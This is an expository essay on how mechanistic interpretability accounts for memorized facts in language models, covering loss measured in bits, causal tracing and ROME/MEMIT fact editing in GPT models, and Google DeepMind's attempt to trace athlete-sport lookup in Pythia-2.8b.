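# Memorized facts in mechanistic explanations of neural network performance

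## What it means to explain low loss, and what an arbitrary fact is

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to show how the numbers inside such a network produce those probabilities. Some good predictions come from procedures the network carries out, such as addition. Others depend on facts that no procedure could work out, such as a stranger's birthday or the sport an athlete plays, and it is not obvious where those facts belong in an explanation.

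A language model correctly gives a high probability to "Obama" after "Barack" and to 85 after "47 + 38 =", so it gets the last digit of the sum, 5, right.

A mechanism inside the model explains its answer to the sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to 28 neurons in a single layer. These neurons represent a sum as positions on several circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the position on the circle of 10 gives the last digit. To check that the model uses this mechanism, the researchers copied part of its internal state on "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model then answered February, which is month 14 if the count restarts after December, about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)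 describes a single neuron, in a version of the same model tuned to follow instructions, that tracks the last digit of the sum across 10,000 addition problems. Someone who understood these parts could predict the model's answer to a sum that isn't in its training text.

Researchers can look for the place in the network that links "Barack" to "Obama", but the link leads to that surname and not another because the training text paired the two names. The deeper reasons for the pairing lie outside the network, in family history and American politics, so an explanation based on the network alone seems to end at the training data.

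### The parts of a language model

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training scores each prediction by its loss, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half, 10 bits when p is one in 1,024, and zero when p is 1. Loss therefore measures how unexpected the token was. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) explain in *How much do language models memorize?* that it is also roughly the number of bits someone would need to record the token using the model's predictions. When loss on a text is low, those predictions already supply most of the information needed to reproduce it.

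A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training starts them at random values and improves them by gradient descent. A program runs the network on a batch of text, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times. A rule for addition and an entry for Obama both end up in the weights because they lower the loss, without anyone writing them in. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations, the values the network computes as it processes an input, differ from one input to the next.

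Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work has adopted. The network turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at that token's position to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using thousands of neurons that each compute one activation from the stream and add a contribution back to it. The last step, the unembedding, converts the final total into probabilities for the next token.

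A circuit is a subgraph of the network whose parts have stated roles and together carry out a task. Llama's mechanism for addition fits that description fairly well. Information about both numbers reaches the final position, the MLP at layer 18 combines it into a sum, and later layers turn the sum into an answer.

Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" can take a much shorter route. Elhage and colleagues point out that every transformer has a direct path from embedding to unembedding that skips all the layers. This path uses only the current token, so at best it reproduces how often each token follows each other token in the training text. In larger models it seems to help with pairs that general rules of grammar miss, such as their example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". It is probably not the only route, since *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) shows that under 0.2% of a model's weights, most of them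 in the first MLP layer, suffice for basic predictions of the next token from the current one.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's weights and internal states produce its behavior, rather than just recording its inputs and outputs. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain networks mathematically, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves random math problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. Explaining low loss mechanistically means deriving from the weights that the loss will be low. Facts complicate this, because the loss depends on them as much as on the arithmetic.

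### Facts, rules and exceptions

An arbitrary fact is an input-output pair that nobody can work out from other pairs, so a network has to store it. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help to work out a new one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should invent answers for at least a fifth of them. Spelling is different because it has patterns that carry over to new words.

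"Arbitrary" does not mean uncaused. Every birthday has a cause, but the cause is not in the list of other people's birthdays.

A lookup table is an explicit list of inputs and their outputs, and for arbitrary facts it is the obvious method. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in a post on how language models recall facts, defines pure memorization as a task where past examples give no advantage on new ones beyond the base rates of the answers. That LeBron James plays for the Lakers says little about Donovan Mitchell's team. (The team also puts the distinction in terms of features, those specific to one example against those that many examples share.)

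Full generalization lies at the other extreme. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them or may be able to multiply, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

Much of language falls in between. Adding "s" forms the plural of most English nouns but not of "child", so a speaker needs both the rule and a list of exceptions. Google DeepMind calls this memorization with rules of thumb and thinks that many lookups of real facts belong here, including which sport an athlete plays. An athlete's name can hint at where they come from, which changes how likely they are to play each sport. Real collections of facts are therefore usually somewhat less arbitrary than they look.

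A general method can also rely on a memorized table. School addition uses a table of one hundred one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Those hundred entries are enough to add numbers of any length, whereas an entry for one person's birthday is useful only for that person.

ARC uses a wider term, "empirical regularity", for a pattern that a model matches only because it appears in the data. According to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024), some weights may have no explanation beyond being tuned to match an average in the data. For example, it is an arbitrary fact that "Obama" goes with "Barack", and an empirical regularity that "Obama" comes next in, say, 90% of cases rather than 70%.

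### The cost of a fact in bits

Suppose a question has k possible answers, all equally likely to anyone who doesn't know the correct one. Such a person can do no better than give each answer probability 1/k, for a loss of −log₂(1/k) = log₂ k bits. With two possible answers, the loss is 1 bit. A birthday has 365 possible answers (Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong dates for each right one), so the loss is log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A network that has stored the birthday avoids nearly all of this loss each time the question comes up.

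Storing the facts takes the same number of bits. With N such facts there are kᴺ possible tables of answers. A string of b bits can take only 2ᵇ values, so a scheme that can record every possible table needs at least N log₂ k bits. For a thousand birthdays that is about 8,500 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) states the same bound for networks. If a model can learn every such table perfectly, its weights must be able to hold at least N log₂ k bits.

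No code can shorten most tables of random facts by much. If a full table takes L bits, there are 2^L possible tables but fewer than 2^(L−10) strings that are at least 11 bits shorter, so any code can shorten fewer than one table in a thousand by 11 or more bits. Morris and colleagues used this when they trained networks on random strings. Such strings have no pattern, so any information the network has about a particular string must be memorized.

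The bound applies only to a method that must work for any table. *Physics of Language Models* points out that for one fixed dataset, a designer could build the answers into the network's architecture and need no trainable weights. Similarly, one can shorten an explanation by inventing a language in which a particular list of birthdays has a one-word name, but the language's dictionary must then contain the information in that list.

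The other qualification is that real answers are rarely equally likely. If nine in ten athletes on a list play baseball and the rest play tennis, the average number of bits needed per athlete drops from 1 to 0.47. A rule with exceptions also takes fewer bits than a table without a rule. If 20 of 1,000 nouns have irregular plurals, marking every noun as regular or irregular takes 1,000 bits, while picking out the 20 exceptions takes about 138, plus the bits needed to spell their plurals. Structure in the data reduces the number of bits needed, but any details it doesn't determine still have to be recorded.

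Average loss can hide an explanation's failure to account for memorized facts, because most tokens in a biography are phrasing. *Physics of Language Models* therefore measures knowledge by the total loss on only the tokens that carry it. If one token in a hundred completes a birthday, an explanation that misses every birthday is off by only 0.085 bits per token on average, so it could look nearly complete without containing any facts.

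### Three places for a fact

Suppose a network has stored a thousand birthdays and recalls them all correctly. An explanation that leaves out the birthdays predicts a loss of 8.5 bits on each, but the real loss is close to zero. There seem to be three ways to account for this difference.

The explanation can list each fact as an entry in a table. It then gets the loss right, but it grows with the number of facts. Google DeepMind argues in a post that the usual style of circuit analysis can't do better for pure memorization, because the parts of such a network have no simpler meaning than their outputs on each example. A full interpretation therefore means writing out the table. The weakness of this approach is that a table exists for every task with a finite number of inputs. A list of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would also predict Llama's correct answers, but it would leave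 out everything that Feucht and colleagues found.

An explanation can take arbitrary facts about the data as premises and derive the network's behavior from them. Some such premises seem unavoidable. Mike Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), notes that no analysis of a model will reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so this has to be measured. Winer is content to learn about the data from samples as long as the understanding of the model itself is mechanistic, though how much one may take as given is in dispute. An explanation that takes a fact as a premise doesn't have to say why the fact is true, but it still has to include the fact and connect it to the weights. If it assumes that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the data, it still has to show that the weights favor "Obama", and the same goes for every other pair.

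An explanation can also leave out the facts and cover only how the network retrieves them: which layers recognize a name, where the answer enters the residual stream, and how later layers turn it into a word. *Bigram Subnetworks*, for example, identifies the weights behind a whole class of predictions without listing the pairs. Work like this can be correct and useful, but it cannot account for the loss by itself. If someone shuffled the birthdays in the training text and trained a second network on the result, the same description of retrieval might fit both networks word for word. Yet on the real birthdays, the first network would have almost no loss and the second would nearly always be wrong.

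A defender of this last option could reply that the weights already contain the facts, so an explanation can point to them there instead of listing them. That is a fair reply if the explanation also gives a way to read the answers off the weights that is simpler than running the network. Otherwise, the reader has to run the model to get the answers, which only produces the record of inputs and outputs that a mechanistic explanation was supposed to improve on.

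An explanation of low loss may have to contain the training data, or at least as many bits as the arbitrary part of the data. Or it may be able to take the facts as premises, or omit them, and still predict the loss. Researchers have tried to locate facts inside networks, edit them, count them, and predict a network's behavior without running it, and in each case they had to account for the facts in some way.

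## Locating and editing facts in GPT models

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The locations of other towers don't imply this answer, so the model's weights must contain it in some form. Researchers have tried to find the part of the network responsible for the answer, change the answer, and trace the steps that produce it. They usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which here are the Space Needle, being in a city, and Seattle. The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object.

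### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for finding the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. This model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, which is small by today's standards.

In causal tracing, the researchers run the same prompt several times. In the first run they change nothing and save every activation. The correct object gets an average probability of 27.0%. In the second run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The network loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and the average probability falls to 8.47%. Then they run the prompt again with the noise, but overwrite one activation, at one token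 position and one layer, with its value from the first run, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that leads to the answer. They repeat this last run for every position and layer to map where that information is.

The map shows strong effects in two places. One is the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The other is the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed.

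MLP layers seem to account for most of the effect at this second place. Restoring their outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same position. However, restoring the output of any single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighboring layers at a time. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trace therefore doesn't identify a single layer that contains the fact.

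Meng and colleagues also restored an early activation while holding the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. This stopped the restoration from working in the lowest layers but not in higher ones. They found no such difference when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

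Some individual traces differ considerably from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the title "Madame", so it may be a good guess based on a French title rather than a stored fact about her.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Activations last only as long as a run, so a stored fact must be in the weights. An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is the input vector, which encodes the subject, and the value v is the output vector, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. W stores the pair if Wk ≈ v.

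*Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes from the laboratory of David Bau, one of the method's inventors, explains the simplest case. Suppose all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular. Multiplying each value v by its key k gives a matrix vkᵀ, and W is the sum of these matrices. Multiplying W by a key then returns exactly that key's value, because every other term contains the product of two perpendicular vectors, which is zero. A matrix can also hold more key-value pairs than it has dimensions, but the keys then cannot all be perpendicular, so retrieval has some error.

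Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) adds a new pair (k′, v′) to such a memory. Let K and V be matrices whose columns are the old keys and values, and assume that training chose W to make the total squared error of WK − V as small as possible. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that keeps this error as small as it can subject to one constraint, W′k′ = v′. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′).

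The derivation starts from the old matrix, which satisfies WC = VKᵀ, the usual condition for a least-squares solution. Adding the constraint changes the condition to W′C = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Requiring W′k′ = v′ then fixes Λ. The change is "rank one", meaning that it is a column times a row. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number k′ᵀC⁻¹k, so subjects whose keys overlap little with the new one should keep their old properties.

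In practice, k′ is the average key that the subject produces after 50 short random texts. To get v′, the researchers search for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP layer's output, makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris". The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built for this purpose. A good edit should make the new answer more likely than the true one, do the same when the prompt has different wording, and leave similar subjects alone. The results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent of cases, were:

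| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins after rewording | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here means further training on the new statement. ROME did about as well on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its text still described Robert Millikan as an astronomer, an error that was present before the edit. Human readers found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact than text generated after the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

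ROME writes one fact at a time, and its performance declines after a few dozen edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between fitting the old key-value pairs and fitting the new ones. Its method, MEMIT, adds Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ to the weight matrix. The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R contains the errors that the old weights make on the new pairs, and C₀ describes the old keys and sets how strongly to preserve their values. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

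After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% in the unedited model. Ten thousand sequential ROME edits left all three figures near 50%, about chance level. Athletes' sports were among the harder facts to change for every method compared. Like ROME, MEMIT needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook."

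### The route from subject to answer

A subject has many properties, and the network has to select the one that the prompt requests. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do this, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. One such prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

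The route starts at the last token of the subject, where early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream. The researchers checked this by applying the model's unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the football player Joe Montana, the list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half the listed tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

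Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked information flowing to that position from the words outside the subject, over a window of several layers, and the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking information from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%. This effect peaked in later layers, which suggests that information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

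Attention then picks out the answer. An attention layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel, each using its own weights to move information between positions. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the model's final answer above every other token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so the heads were doing more than copying the top-ranked token. Some heads also contain facts, which counts against the idea that facts are only in the MLP layers. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer, among that token's ten strongest links.

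Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the last step is less selective than it sounds. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured how much each head adds to the score of each possible next token. (The residual stream is a sum, so one can split the scores among the parts of the network roughly by addition.)

In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. Every group contributes to "Italy", so it can have the highest total score even if no single head ranks it first.

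The subject heads contribute even when what they add is irrelevant. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". The heads that respond to the relation barely depend on the subject, although early results suggest that they depend on it more in larger models.

Adding up contributions in this way roughly separates the arbitrary part of a fact from the rest. Raising the scores of all countries lowers the loss on every question about a country and requires no knowledge of the Colosseum, but choosing Italy does. An explanation of low loss has to cover both effects. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit studies for measuring only the difference between two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John", which leaves out how the model comes to answer with a name at all.

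### Whether edits confirm the location

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They report that ROME and MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the trace at that layer.

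Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison calls for caution because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they tried erasing and strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did best when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

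Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the residual stream. If so, a successful edit shows that the edited layer can supply an answer, but not that the original answer came from that layer.

*Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models* (Meng, 2024), a master's-level summary of the work from MIT, still describes factual recall as a "sparse, localizable computation" in the MLP weights. The best support for this description comes from averages over many facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits carry over to new wordings best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues report on their project page that edits to late attention layers change the answer to the original prompt but completely fail to carry over to other wordings.

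Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, and they agree that ROME works better on average at that token than elsewhere. Their result also fits the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If that conjecture is right, ROME's success at one layer is weak evidence about where the model stored a particular fact before the edit, but better evidence that an MLP matrix can work as a key-value memory.

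### Other models, side effects and competing context

The emphasis on MLP layers may be specific to some models, so findings about where one model stores facts can't be assumed to hold for another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues had already noticed stronger early attention in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL.

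Edits also do damage as they accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another and found that they increasingly affected other facts and that the model lost earlier edits. It lost almost three times fewer edits with MEMIT than with ROME. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer and relation from the weights altered by even a single ROME edit. An inserted fact can therefore produce the right output but be stored differently in the weights from a learned one.

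Training can also change a model's answer without removing the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but often accepted both the old and the new when asked whether a given answer was correct. These updates used ordinary fine-tuning, so ROME might behave differently. CounterFact wouldn't reveal the problem, however, because its tests evaluate what a model writes, not whether it still judges the old statement to be correct.

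A model may also have memorized a fact and not use it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often. Most models also gave it more often for countries that people write about a lot, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. For some relations, small models followed the prompt because they had not memorized an answer. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt.

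Rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by 80 percentage points or more. For Pythia-2.8b, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some other models, irrelevant text lowered that share. So predicting a model's answers would require knowing both which facts are in its weights and when it uses them.

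### What an account of retrieval leaves out

A ROME edit is similar to the thought experiment of shuffling the birthdays in a training text. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris changes only the value that the matrix returns for the subject's key, so the same description of how the model retrieves the location fits before and after the edit. But the loss on a text that places the tower in Seattle goes from low to high.

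ROME's mathematics represents the old facts as the matrices K and V, but nobody has a copy of either. The MEMIT paper acknowledges this and points out that the update needs only a summary of the old keys, which researchers can estimate by running ordinary text through the model. The method thus assumes that the old facts are there and protects them on average, but the only fact it specifies is the new one, which the researcher supplies.

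One could see this as a sensible division of labor. Beckmann (2026) argues in the philosophical paper *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that in recall the input only triggers the answer, while the weights store its content. If Michael Jordan had only played baseball, a network trained in that world might retrieve his sport in just the same way. An account of how networks retrieve facts should leave out the particular facts, because it is supposed to hold for all of them.

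An explanation of why the loss is low has a gap if it leaves out the memorized facts. Fouilhé and colleagues' test covers 218 countries. Someone who knows the route through the network, but not which capital goes with which country, would have a loss of about 7.8 bits on each question. More detail about the route doesn't reduce this loss unless it includes a way to read the capitals from the weights.

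Geva and colleagues' search for links inside attention heads comes closest to such a reading. But they started from the answer and checked whether any head had it among its ten strongest links. A reader who didn't know the answer would have many lists of ten candidates and no obvious way to choose among them. Chughtai and colleagues can read attributes from the output of a subject head, but only after running the earlier layers to build up the subject's representation, so their method partly relies on running the model.

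The division of labor is fair if someone supplies the capitals as premises, but the work on retrieval still doesn't connect each capital to the weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to make that connection for athletes and their sports, down to individual neurons, and did not succeed.

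## Looking up athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

Pythia-2.8b completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how the weights of this open model turn the name into the sport. The team narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers but could not work out how those layers perform it. The team then argued that for facts like these there may be little to find beyond the list of athletes and their sports.

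The team chose facts to study superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons that also help represent others. Learning one more fact would always lower the loss a little, so training should favor storing as many as possible. Names of people looked especially suitable because many people share a first name or surname, so the network usually has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve anything.

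### Reducing the circuit to five layers

The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, an open database. They kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport Pythia predicted with a probability above 50%. Each prompt opened with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, which indicated that the answer should be a sport but didn't favor any of the three.

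This filter lets in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it had not memorized, it would get about 333 right, and those athletes would enter the dataset as if it had memorized their sports. The 50% threshold reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Google DeepMind then worked backward from the answer. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and let the change affect only the final unembedding. A few attention heads had a large effect. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, which mostly reads from the last token of the athlete's name. The next five most important heads depended heavily on its output. The sport must therefore be in the residual stream at the name before head 20 copies it.

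What the head copies is a linear function of the stream, and the unembedding is linear too. By multiplying their weights, the researchers got a simple classifier with one direction in activation space for each sport. They could then cut away more and more of the model and check how often the classifier still found the right sport:

| What remains of the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything (the filter guarantees this figure) | 100 |
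| Layers 0 to 15, then the classifier | 98 |
| The same, without text before the name or attention from layer 2 on | 94 |
| The same, with the classifier at layer 6 | 85 |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81 |

The third row shows that the model looks up the sport when it reads the name, whether or not the prompt has mentioned sports. Most of attention's contribution comes from layers 0 and 1, where it combines the parts of the name.

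For names of two tokens, such as "Tim Duncan", the input to layer 2 is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname, and each could be looked up in a table. Only MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons, remain between this sum and the classifier. Google DeepMind reports that this extracted model gives the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of two-token names. It is part of the language model and was not trained separately.

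The circuit analysis was successful up to this point. The network combines the tokens, looks up the athlete and extracts the sport. The analysis describes the combining and extracting steps fairly completely, but not the lookup.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

A linear function of the first name and surname can't reliably distinguish real athletes from invented ones whose names recombine theirs. Suppose a detector adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname and responds when the total passes a threshold. The totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, together contain the same four scores as the totals for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If both real players pass the threshold, at least one of the invented ones must pass too.

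The network therefore needs something like a logical AND, which a single neuron can compute. For example, a neuron could add 1 if the first name is Michael, add 1 if the surname is Jordan, subtract 1, and output zero if the result is negative. It would output 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

Google DeepMind called its simplest hypothesis single-step detokenization. Under this hypothesis, many neurons each compute ANDs directly from the name's tokens, and each adds to the residual stream all the stored facts about the athletes it detects. The team chose this hypothesis because it makes strong predictions, but three of them failed.

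If every neuron works directly from the tokens, the five MLP layers should not depend on each other. The researchers replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with its average value, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. This result alone might still be consistent with neurons working directly from the tokens, because layer 2 could be changing every name in the same fixed way and later layers could be adjusting for it.

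The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers collected nine facts that Pythia gets right about Michael Jordan, including his shirt number, his college's state and his film *Space Jam*. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderately correlated pair was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps just because both answers are years.

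The last test measured where the model computes the AND. The researchers took a neuron's activation on Michael Jordan, subtracted its average activations on other Michaels and on other Jordans, and added its average on athletes with neither name. The result is 1 for an AND (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and zero for a neuron that only adds separate contributions from the two names. Among the neurons that write the sport for head 20 to read, the median neuron's own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of this result. Much of the rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had already combined the names.

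These failures suggested a two-stage process, which the team called hash and lookup. A hash function gives even similar inputs random-looking outputs that don't resemble each other. On this hypothesis, the early MLP layers scramble the sum of the two names until Michael Jordan and Michael Smith have nearly perpendicular representations. Later layers then match the scrambled name to a sport. The early layers would need no information about athletes, because scrambling works equally well on any name.

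The pure form of this hypothesis is also false. The researchers trained a classifier on each layer's activations for 80% of the athletes and tested it on the rest. Scrambling should have kept accuracy at chance level until the lookup began, but accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. MLP outputs were also larger for real athletes than for invented combinations of their names, even in the early layers. The hypothesis did correctly predict that MLP layers would break down the additive structure of the names, and most of them went 60% to 70% of the way toward destroying it.

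The team thinks a weaker version may be partly true, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport. However, almost any result would fit this version. In one experiment, the researchers removed the part of each athlete's activations that lay in the span of the other athletes' activations. A neuron could still identify baseball players slightly better than chance from what remained, which looked like evidence of a separate entry for each athlete. The researchers later realized that a "plays baseball" signal shared by all the players would produce the same result if mixed with enough noise.

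That neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, was the clearest structure the researchers found. It is more active on a random baseball player than on a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the full model's loss on baseball players by 70%. Part of its role is to amplify information from earlier layers, but the 89% fell only to about 83% when they removed the directions most closely connected with that role.

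On Wikipedia text, even this neuron also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A commenter on the post noted that the second case may make sense, because the neuron lowers the score of American football, which has no goalkeepers. The neuron detects the answer, baseball, but doesn't explain how the network gets from a particular name to that answer.

### The argument that pure lookup has no circuit

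After this result, the Google DeepMind team asked whether a better explanation exists. Its answer depends on a distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, describes an input so specifically that it is of little use for any other input. A macrofeature, such as having the first name George, applies to many inputs. The terms are modeled on physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only quantities like temperature and pressure.

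The argument runs as follows:

1. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature of the inputs helps to predict the answer. If one did, examples already seen would help with new ones, and the task would not be pure memorization.
2. The only features that determine the answer are therefore microfeatures. A network may also represent macrofeatures that have no bearing on the answer. Pythia does carry "first name is George" through all five layers, but this doesn't settle which sport an athlete plays.
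3. On a finite list of inputs, every neuron's activation is a weighted sum of microfeatures, and so is every sum of neurons. The weights are simply the activations on each input.
4. These sums have no simpler meaning, because a simpler meaning would be a relevant macrofeature, and there are none.
5. A circuit needs intermediate values that mean something. Pure lookup has no such values, so the only full interpretation is to write out the table of inputs and answers.

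The team illustrates the third step with a hypothetical neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James, a basketball player, and 1 on Aaron Judge, a baseball player. One can describe it as 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + ..., with a term for each athlete. The feature is_LeBron_James equals 1 for James and 0 for everyone else, so the formula gives 3 for James. The formula is exactly correct, but it only lists the neuron's outputs.

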